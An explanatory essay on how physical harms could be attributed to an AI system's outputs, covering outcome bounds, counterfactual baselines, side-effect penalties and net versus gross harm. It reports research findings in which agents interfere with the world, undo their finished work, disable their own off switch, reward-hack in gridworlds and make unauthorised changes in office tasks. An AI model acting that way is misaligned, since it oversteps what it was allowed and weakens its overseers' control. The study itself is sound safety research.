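# Attributing downstream physical effects to an AI system's outputs

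## Limits on physical outcomes and why they need a rule of attribution

An AI system affects the physical world through its outputs. An output is anything the system emits that can affect the world outside it, such as a design, advice, a prediction or a control signal. People and other machines act on outputs, sometimes for years, and some of the results are harmful. Attributing downstream physical effects means deciding which of these results count as the system's doing.

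Attribution matters in AI safety because some researchers want numerical limits on what an AI system may do to the physical world. Such a limit, called a physical outcome bound, caps a physical quantity, such as the number of deaths or fires within a stated period, or the probability that the quantity passes a threshold. Checking the bound requires knowing which deaths or fires to count. Courts have long faced the same problem with people and companies. The attributable outcome is the part of a physical outcome that a stated rule counts against the AI system, and writing that rule involves several choices.

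### Rules about outputs and rules about outcomes

Many rules that developers write for AI systems concern what the system itself outputs or does. For example, a person can check the rule "Never print a recipe for nerve gas" by reading the text. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, has a short list of prohibitions called "hard constraints". They restrict only Claude's own actions. Claude must never assist in a bioweapons attack, but the constraints do not direct it to prevent attacks by others. Claude can therefore always comply by refusing, and the constraints can never conflict with one another.

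Anthropic accepts some unattractive results in exchange for this predictability. Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's much more dangerous attack. Anthropic also concedes that Claude could unknowingly contribute to a global pandemic without violating a constraint, because the constraints centrally concern cases where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it is doing something prohibited.

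An outcome rule would cover that pandemic. It might require that the chance of this system's outputs killing more than 100 people within ten years stay below one in a million. Reading the outputs will not settle whether a system meets this rule. If an output is a battery design, for example, whether the batteries burn anyone depends on who builds them, where they are installed and who maintains them. Dalrymple (2024) makes the same distinction in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme. Rules about the relation between inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as robustness against tampered inputs, "but not any physical kind of safety". Expressing physical safety requires a world model, a mathematical description of what happens in the world as a result of a given output.

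Safety engineers in older industries already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot needs limits on its force because it handles frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, mostly assess the model on its own, for instance by testing whether it could help someone build a bioweapon.

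McDermid and colleagues also report that a component is hard to analyse when its use is unknown. One of them advised on an electric car motor that might sit at every wheel, at the front wheels and the rear axle, or only at the rear. Analysing all the possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. An AI system that produces designs for many buyers presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

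### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how outcome rules could work in practice. It argues that AI systems in critical roles should have quantitative safety guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing alone cannot provide these guarantees because testers may miss a dangerous case.

The framework has three parts. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system, or a single output, against the specification and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. At best, the certificate is a proof that the system always meets the specification. It may instead be a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the right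 answer as computation increases. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs reach the world only after the verifier has approved them.

Under the formal definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" relevant to the specification, overestimating them where feasible. For a battery design, that could include factories, installers, repair crews and a decade of weather. Dalrymple and colleagues soften the demand on the world model somewhat. It need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification in question, and it can allow for a set of possible human actions instead of predicting one.

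But modelling every relevant effect does not show which ones the system caused. The definition covers the system and its environment together, so the model includes both the fires the system caused and the fires that would have started anyway, and the specification has to separate them. According to the paper, this is hard because a rule against actions that may plausibly cause harm to a human needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and neither is easy to write in general.

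Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues from information theory that any specification of a concept like "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Young instead proposes safety bounds that are enforced physically, whatever state the software is in. Counting deaths or fires avoids much of the vagueness of "harm", but it does not solve the problem of causation. Physical enforcement does not solve it either, at least for designs and advice, because a limit built into the machine that designs a battery does not constrain the battery that somebody else builds from the design.

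A more general objection is that the guarantees describe a model and not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, grants this but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The essay adds that a monitor can compare the running system with the model's predictions and hand control to a more conservative backup when they diverge, and that the guarantee can cover a short period, after which the system needs a new one. These are good answers for a controller that someone can switch off, but they help less with a design, because the batteries stay in the field after the AI system that designed them has stopped running.

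### Where the work stands in 2026

The main public effort to build such guarantees is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits in a physical or partly physical domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

That plan has changed a good deal. In November 2025 the programme stopped its search for a team to run its machine-learning strand. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably soon be developed anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical processes.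 According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. The agency is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs about production-grade software and hardware. The first round of physical applications, which includes work on pharmaceutical supply chains, continues to its scheduled end.

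Under the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis (Ammann, May 2026), the programme puts cybersecurity first and finishes at the end of 2027. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The wider field has moved in a similar direction. A newsletter once titled "Progress in GSAI" became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still likes the 2024 paper but calls the old framing "very scifi" and sees more to gain from easier, less controversial work. The writer also thinks the word "guarantee" doesn't convey the idea of several imperfect layers of defence.

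This is something of a setback for attribution because limits on physical outcomes have lost a planned testing ground. Applying those limits requires asking what would have happened in the world without the system. A proof that a program lacks a certain class of bug doesn't require this, since it concerns the program and some assumptions about its inputs and attackers.

### Why a cap on raw outcomes fails

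A limit on physical outcomes needs a rule for attributing them to the AI system, because otherwise it also counts harm the system didn't cause. Suppose a rule requires the probability of more than 1,000 deaths in a country within a year to stay below one in a million. In any large country, more than 1,000 people die every year whatever an AI system does, so every possible output would break the rule, as would producing no output.

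Even if the cap is raised to allow for ordinary deaths, it will be too strict in some years and too lax in others because of events unrelated to the system. In a country where about 600,000 people die in a typical year, the limit might be set at 650,000. A bad influenza winter could raise the year's total to 660,000, putting the system in breach even if it had done nothing. In a mild year with 590,000 deaths from other causes, the system could kill almost 60,000 people and still comply.

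A cap that counts every death also creates bad incentives. Preventing any death, including one from traffic, smoking or surgery, would help a system stay under the cap, so a capable system built to satisfy it would have a reason to close roads or overrule doctors. Anthropic's hard constraints avoid this problem because refusal always satisfies them, whereas doing nothing may violate the cap.

Loose wording can accidentally create a raw cap, which limits harm regardless of its cause. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". Read literally, that covers a resident who chokes on dinner in the next room. The phrase is presumably meant to cover only harm from the robot, but a verifier checks the formula it is given.

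Raw caps make sense where the outcome is the system's job, or where hardly anything else could produce it. Another of the paper's examples is an AI agent that designs geoengineering schemes, with a stable climate as the specification. If a government gave an agent that task, it would mainly want to know whether the climate was stable, and the agent's share in any failure would be secondary. Most AI systems aren't given responsibility for an outcome in this way and don't have that much control over one.

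### The general form of a bound

A usable physical outcome bound has the form

P(attributable harm within T exceeds B) ≤ ε

Here T is the time window, the period after an output within which effects count. B is the threshold, in deaths, fires or some other physical unit, and ε is the largest probability of crossing it that society will tolerate. In the earlier example, T is ten years, B is 100 deaths and ε is one in a million. A regulator could set several pairs of B and ε, with smaller probabilities for larger disasters. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar limit, the "societal risk curve", which sets how often per year adverse events of each size may occur. The probability P comes from the world model, but "attributable" is difficult to define.

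Dalrymple's sample specification offers one rule of attribution. It limits the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing, with the unknowns resolved in the same way. In effect, one fixes everything uncertain, such as the weather or a hidden flaw in a cable, and runs the world model twice, once with the AI acting and once with it inactive. An injury counts only if it occurs in the first run and not in the second. This is essentially the but-for test from law, under which something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The rule excludes background deaths, since a person whom influenza would have killed anyway dies in both runs. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps the idea and gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

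A but-for comparison makes caution harder to define. If a bound limits fires outright, a model that overestimates fires errs on the safe side. A but-for bound compares what the model predicts with and without the AI's output, and overestimating fires in both cases can hide fires the AI caused. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a building would have burned down without the AI, the fire that the AI caused there is not counted. A cautious verifier has to assume the worst about what happens with the AI's output and the best about what would happen without it.

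### An example with grid batteries

An invented example illustrates the choices involved in defining "attributable". An AI system designs a battery that stores electricity for the grid, and an operator installs 10,000 of them. The operator inspects the batteries for the first five years, then stops. Without the AI's design, the operator would have installed an older design whose fire rate does not depend on inspection. The table gives the number of fires per year across all 10,000 batteries.

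| Course of events | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| AI design, inspections skipped from year 6 (what happens) | 3 | 12 |
| AI design, inspections continued | 3 | 4 |
| Older design, inspected or not | 4 | 4 |

Anyone counting how many of these fires are attributable to the AI system must first choose a baseline, which is the course of events to compare with the actual one. Two obvious candidates are that the operator uses the older design and that the operator installs no batteries.

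The rule must also specify whether to allow netting. The AI design causes fewer fires than the older one in the early years and more in the later years, and netting would subtract the early reduction from the later total.

The extra fires after year 5 also depend on the operator's decision to stop inspecting. Deciding whether to attribute them to the output therefore requires a path rule, which defines which causal routes from output to outcome count, including whether routes through human decisions do.

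Other systems may also have contributed. If the operator stopped inspecting on the advice of a second AI system, the rule needs a way to divide the fires between the designer and the adviser, or a reason to attribute every fire to both.

Finally, someone must set the time window. If it closes after five years, none of the fires that followed the skipped inspections are counted.

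## Choosing what the outcome is compared with

Most of the candidate baselines come from research on keeping an AI agent from disturbing the world more than its task requires. That research mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may leave the vase in its path out of the reward, and the robot will knock the vase over if that saves time.

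One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward at each time step t of

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

The first term is the task reward for taking action a_t when the world is in state s_t. In the second term, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state at the same moment, and d measures how far apart the two are. β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the task reward. A sensible β is large enough that the robot walks round the vase, but small enough that a cooking robot still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

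Unlike a penalty, a physical outcome bound caps harm instead of trading it against reward, and it covers deaths or fires instead of every change. But it needs the same comparison state s′. A system built to stay under a bound also has much the same incentives as an agent built to keep its penalty low, so the mistakes researchers found with penalties are a fair guide to what could go wrong with bounds.

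### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system started. It requires no prediction, because one only has to record that state and compare every later state with it. With this baseline, every later change is attributed to the system, even if someone else caused it.

Comparing the outcome with the starting state works if nothing else in the environment changes. Otherwise it leads to interference, where the system stops changes that others would have made because those changes add to its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square. But an eaten dish can't return to its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

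*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave a formal definition of an interference incentive. It sets the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effects term is left. Let W_π(s₀) be the total the agent can expect from the starting state s₀ if it follows policy π, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The rule creates an interference incentive if some policy π has W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀). An agent without a task should have nothing to gain by acting. A raw cap on deaths fails this test too, because it gives the agent an incentive to close roads.

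### A world without the system

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose a different comparison: the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. Their AI maximises U = u − μR, where u is its goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. To give "never switched on" a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. One version of R describes the world by a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and takes the largest gap in probability for any combination V of their values:

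R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The formula compares probabilities because the two worlds will always differ in detail. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this a high impact, because many minor things could have swung such an election.

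The problem gets worse over long periods. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, note that lifting a finger could alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Small actions must also change who dies, since over ten years almost any output will change which drivers meet at which junction. Dalrymple's sample specification compares two runs of the world person by person. With a detailed enough world model, it would count against the system every crash victim who would otherwise have lived, however many others the same disturbance had saved. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that better forecasting makes this worse, because a system that foresees every small consequence will rate all its actions as high-impact and may end up doing nothing.

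Comparing only probabilities avoids this but can hide harm. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a visitor who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. If an agent protected the vase on those occasions but smashed it equally often on others, the chance of a broken vase would still be 10%, as if the agent had done nothing. They would prefer to keep the visitor's behaviour the same in both worlds. That is easy in a simulator, where the random seed can be reused, but they say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else. A workable compromise is probably to fix the few unknowns that matter, such as a hidden flaw in a cable, and average over the rest.

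Later researchers mostly use the inaction baseline, in which the system is present but does nothing from the start. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's version, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For a commercial product the difference may be large. Suppose an operator dismisses its safety inspectors because it has bought an AI monitoring system. Accidents that follow count against the system if the comparison is with a world where nobody switched it on, but not with one where it ran and stayed silent. Armstrong and Levinstein saw the difficulty and proposed sealing the AI in a box so that people outside couldn't tell whether it was active, but no company could sell a product that way.

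Both baselines remove the reason to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi with or without the agent. But they can lead to offsetting, in which the system undoes the effects of a finished task to return the world to the baseline. In another of the 2018 examples, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every later step. The agent's best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

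A bound that counts only extra harm gives a system no such reason to undo its good work, but it can miss harm the system causes. Suppose a medical AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died in March, then kills the same patient with a wrong prescription in June. Without the AI, the patient would already have been dead by June, so the count of extra deaths for the year is zero.

### Inaction one step at a time

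The stepwise inaction baseline removes offsetting by comparing the outcome with the state that would have followed if the system had skipped only its latest action. Its earlier actions are part of the baseline, so each action counts once, when the system takes it. After the agent has lifted the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the comparison world too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

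On its own, this baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing more, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that follows the drop, so the penalty applies to the action that dropped it.

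Naiff and Goel describe a closely related rule, the future inaction baseline, which compares what the system is about to do with a world in which it stops acting from now on. This has the advantage of needing only a forecast from the present, with no reconstruction of a past that never happened. The forecast has to run long enough to catch delayed effects, and how long that should be is a separate question. The system also has to be judged on one action at a time. If it chooses a whole plan lasting τ steps, the rule becomes an ordinary inaction baseline that starts now and lasts τ steps. The rule then brings back offsetting within those steps and misses anything that happens afterwards.

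### The gridworld experiments of 2018

Krakovna and colleagues compared the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. They trained a simple learning agent over 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best-performing one. On their scale, 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the bad behaviour.

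They also tried three versions of the distance d. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals has changed. Counting variations in how these treat delay and improvement, the vase test covered eight penalties for each baseline.

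| Baseline | Sushi restaurant | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference (score 0) with relative reachability and attainable utility | Desired behaviour |
| Inaction from the start | Close to the best possible score | Offsetting with five of the eight penalties |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to the best possible score | Desired behaviour |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. The safety rule therefore produced most of the bad behaviour, even at its best setting.

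Some of the exceptions are less reassuring than they look. With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty did not lead to interference, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence. With the inaction baseline, two penalties did not lead to offsetting because they counted lifting the vase as reversible and so did not penalize it. Another led to offsetting only some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete training. In a further test with the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only lost options led agents to disable their own off switch.

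In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to do other tasks later. The agent took the customer's sushi once per episode without a baseline and never with an inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the reward, as would be necessary in any larger environment, the agent took the sushi an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline.

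All of this work is a proof of concept on toy problems. The agents in the 2018 experiments also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and nobody has such a model for grid batteries over a decade.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction is a poor reference wherever stopping causes harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a smaller version of the problem on a winding road, where the car would always crash if the agent did nothing. A stepwise rule therefore doesn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

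The same would apply to a system that balances an electricity grid, one of the uses ARIA originally had in mind. If the grid collapses whenever the controller stops, a rule that compares total injuries would not count those from a substation fire the controller started, so long as a blackout would have hurt more people. Dalrymple's specification is somewhat better because it compares outcomes for each person, so a worker burned at the substation counts unless the blackout would have harmed the same worker.

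Moving the comparison back to the start of the journey helps only if the car was parked then. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline is supposed to represent what happens by default, even if that is unsafe, and that the agent didn't cause a bad default. This argument is convincing for influenza deaths but much less so for the car, where the default is a crash only because someone put the agent in control. The never-switched-on baseline handles the car case better, since without the agent the human would have gone on driving.

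Another option is to use a modest but competent policy, such as following the road, as the baseline instead of inaction. Lindner and colleagues consider this possible where experts already know a safe policy, but say that designing one can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible. In a comment on Victoria Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), another researcher suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction. Safety engineers often have a suitable policy already. For example, if a grid controller has a conservative backup for emergencies, the backup's performance is a natural baseline.

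Inaction can also leave an existing harm in place. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the stepwise inaction baseline in a gridworld based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In the basic version, the vat stood on the agent's shortest path, and an agent with only a task reward smashed it, accidentally freeing the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes. The figure fell to 0.3% when the researchers added a side-effect penalty, and rose to 99.8% when they also added a separate reward for empathy. Leaving the person in the vat incurs no penalty because they would still be there if the agent did nothing, whereas breaking the vat counts as a change. That may be acceptable for a limit on what a system may cause, but people who want the system to rescue anyone will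 have to specify that separately.

### Offsetting that is worth having

The 2018 results seem to favour the stepwise baseline, but two years later Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing outcomes with inaction from the start. They had come to think that some offsetting is good. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise rule with rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the open door and the broken vase are the default, so it has no reason to turn back. If the outcome is instead compared with a world in which the agent never left the house, closing the door removes the harm.

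In a more alarming case from Vika, an agent accelerates a car along a straight road towards its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further on. Once the car is moving, it will run the light if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise rule does not penalise hitting the pedestrian and would probably penalise braking. In a comment, Armstrong adds that the rule makes the agent inconsistent over time, meaning that its current preferences conflict with its later ones.

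The choice of baseline matters for a physical outcome bound, as the battery example shows. Suppose the AI system that designed the batteries is still running in year 6 and learns that the operator has stopped inspecting them. A warning that got inspections restarted would cut the fires from 12 a year to 4. If the comparison is with a world in which the system never produced its design, the warning reduces the fires attributed to the system by 8 a year. Under the stepwise rule, the design is already part of the baseline, so the 12 fires are the default and none are attributed to the system if it stays silent. Any rule meant to encourage warnings and recalls has to keep counting the effects of earlier outputs.

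That leaves the problem of bad offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt. For Lindner and colleagues, it is desirable to undo a step that was only a means to completing the task, such as opening the door, but not to undo what the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase. This distinction is hard to express in a formula.

Krakovna and colleagues would use the task reward to prevent offsetting. The designer should reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it, so that the agent loses reward by putting it back. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being shut down.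 They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

Vika also describes a hybrid that runs the inaction baseline from the start but restarts it from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward. The vase is then safe because the comparison restarts once it is off the belt, and the agent still has a reason to close the door on the way to the shop. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completions. Naiff and Goel instead suggest allowing some offsetting, but only in the short term, because reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm when other people may have planned around it. For example, a city that has relied on a new battery for eight years would not want the designer to restore the old grid.

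### Tests on language-model agents

The agents studied in these debates are mostly simple learners in small grid worlds. Recent tests of agents built on language models cover similar mistakes, but they don't compare the outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four language models, including GPT-5-mini, into text versions of older gridworlds. In one, a box blocks the way, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner where the agent can't retrieve it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same kind of room, where the quick route earns 45 points on the score the agent sees but only 35 on a hidden safety score, while a slightly longer route earns 43 on both. In Çağatan and Zhao's runs, the visible scores were on average between 6 and 10 points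 higher than the hidden ones, which suggests that the models often left the box somewhere bad. But the hidden score relies on a penalty that the designers wrote in advance for this particular box, so it doesn't test any general method of working out what the agent changed.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is closer to practical use. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two messages have that subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

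This test compares the outcome with a list of changes that the user authorised. This avoids counterfactuals, and it gives an agent no credit for later reversing an unauthorised change. But it works because nothing else changes the simulated office while the agent is working, so the agent must have made every change. The test also measures breaches of permission, not how much harm they do. Nobody could write such a list for a battery, because the operator authorises its installation but not any fires that result.

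### Replacement and marginal risk

Comparing a system with nothing is also misleading if somebody else would have done the job. Armstrong and Levinstein point out in a footnote that if the gas blocked the start signal, the designers would probably try again. The "world without the AI" would then contain the same AI a little later, and its measured impact would be close to zero. They suggest preventing the AI from taking such attempts into account.

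A replacement baseline instead compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if another tool or person had done the work. Armstrong and Levinstein also describe an early version of this, in which a human, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages answers whenever the AI is off. They saw that this gives the AI a reason to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more, so they compare only cases in which the advice succeeded. For example, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick replaces its choice when it is off. The world with the AI on must then resemble the world in which the random pick happened to be the best performer, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

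*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports another variant, which Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post. It applies to an agent that can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is the agent's expected performance if it always did so. This baseline is attractive for systems that take over an existing job, because the human's record is often available. However, a system may be as dangerous as the human it replaces and still meet the baseline.

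In AI policy, the same idea is usually called marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other available tools. Developers estimate it with trials that compare people working with and without the model, and some legislation similarly exempts information that is already public. The argument for this approach is that withholding a fact found in any chemistry textbook would protect almost nobody, and a rule that counted all resulting harm would make most useful answers look dangerous.

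Developers' safety frameworks rely on this comparison too. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 bases its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

The weakness of comparing a model with what is already available is that each developer can point to the others. Suppose two companies have models that give equally useful help with a weapon. Each company can truthfully say that an attacker it refused would have gone to its competitor, so each model's marginal risk is zero, even though the two together made the attack possible. Each release also becomes part of what is already available, so risk could build up over a long series of models even if each adds only a little.

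OpenAI's fixed date deals with both problems, since no model released after 2021 can be used as an excuse. But the comparison becomes more artificial every year, and a new model may count as dangerous for giving help that free models already give. The same framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly and that it remains more protective than the other developer. Those conditions are sensible, but unlike the fixed date, the provision makes one company's precautions depend on another's. For a physical outcome bound, a fixed date or a comparison that leaves out other AI systems seems safer, because otherwise the bound loosens as the industry becomes more dangerous.

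### The battery example over ten years

For the operator's 10,000 grid batteries, the choice of baseline changes the number of fires attributed to the AI system by dozens. The AI system's design leads to 75 fires over ten years, while the older design would have led to 40. The last row of the table adds a competitor's AI system that would have supplied an equally dangerous design.

| What the operator would have installed otherwise | Fires in that case | Fires attributable to the AI design |
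|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 0 | +75 |
| The older design | 40 | +35 |
| A competitor's equally dangerous AI design | 75 | 0 |

If a regulator allowed 50 attributable fires, the design would fail when compared with no batteries (75 fires) and pass when compared with the older design (35 fires). A starting-state baseline gives 75, assuming the operator had no batteries at the start. An inaction baseline gives 35, because the operator would have bought the older design if this one hadn't existed. It would give 75 only if the operator would have gone without batteries.

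The older design is the better comparison for judging the AI system, since the operator wanted batteries in any case. Comparing with no batteries is more useful to someone deciding whether the grid should have battery storage at all, who would also want to know about the blackouts the batteries prevented. But the figure of 35 is easier to manipulate because it depends on an estimate of the older design's fire rate, whereas a grid without batteries would certainly have no battery fires. The AI system's developer benefits if the estimate is too high. If it were 8 fires a year instead of 4, the older design would have caused 80 fires, and the AI design would appear to have prevented 5.

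The +35 is also a net figure, equal to 40 extra fires in years 6 to 10 minus the 5 that the AI design avoided in years 1 to 5.

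## Whether harm prevented cancels harm caused

Over the first five years, the AI-designed batteries have 15 fires, while the older design would have had 20. Suppose the two designs have different weak points, so these fires all occur at different sites. The AI design then causes 15 fires at sites that would have been safe and prevents 20 at sites that would have burned.

A net bound limits total harm with the system minus total harm without it. A gross bound limits the harm to each person or site that would otherwise have been spared, with no credit for those saved. If w_i is 1 when site i burns with the AI design and 0 when it doesn't, and v_i is the same for the older design, then

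net harm = Σ (w_i − v_i)

gross harm = Σ max(0, w_i − v_i)

Gross harm is 15 fires, and net harm is 15 − 20 = −5. If a regulator allows ten attributable fires in five years, the design breaches the limit if it applies to gross harm, but would meet even a limit of zero on net harm. Dalrymple's sample specification limits gross harm, because it counts everyone harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

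Gross harm depends on which sites burn. If the 15 fires were all at sites that would also have burned with the older design, net harm would still be −5, but gross harm would be zero.

### A measure of counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave the gross reading a general formula. Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The harm to a person is

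h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, x, Y*) − U(a, x, y))]

U is the person's utility, a measure of how well off they are. ā is a default action chosen for comparison, such as giving no treatment, and Y* is the outcome that would have followed it. The expectation E averages over the possible values of Y*, given what actually happened. Benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Subtracting average harm from average benefit gives the ordinary net effect:

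E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h]

An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm if the extra benefit is slightly larger. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If each treatment's effect is independent of whether the patient would have recovered untreated, the results per 100 patients are as follows.

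| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80 | 80 |
| Saved, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Died, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 30 | 30 |

These two treatments are equivalent under a net bound, but the harm measure h is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first. To build that preference into an agent, they subtract λh from its utility, where λ sets how averse the agent is to harm. One unit of harm then needs 1 + λ units of benefit to justify it.

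One test used a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was a zero dose. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg could cut harm by half while giving up 0.2% of the average effect, or by 90% while giving up 2%. These figures come from the model, not from patients who took the lower doses. "Harm" here means only worse symptoms than with no drug, so it leaves out side effects.

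Penalising risk in general is a poor substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can add $10 to the return with certainty. An assistant that penalises variance never takes this option, and if it is cautious enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment instead. It counts market losses as harm it caused, much as a raw cap on deaths counts deaths from influenza.

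*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applied the measure to an AI system's own beliefs. Its results suggest that observers could approximately infer from a system's behaviour how much harm it expects its decisions to cause. That might help distinguish a system that knowingly trades some lives for others from one that predicts badly.

### Adding a default level of welfare

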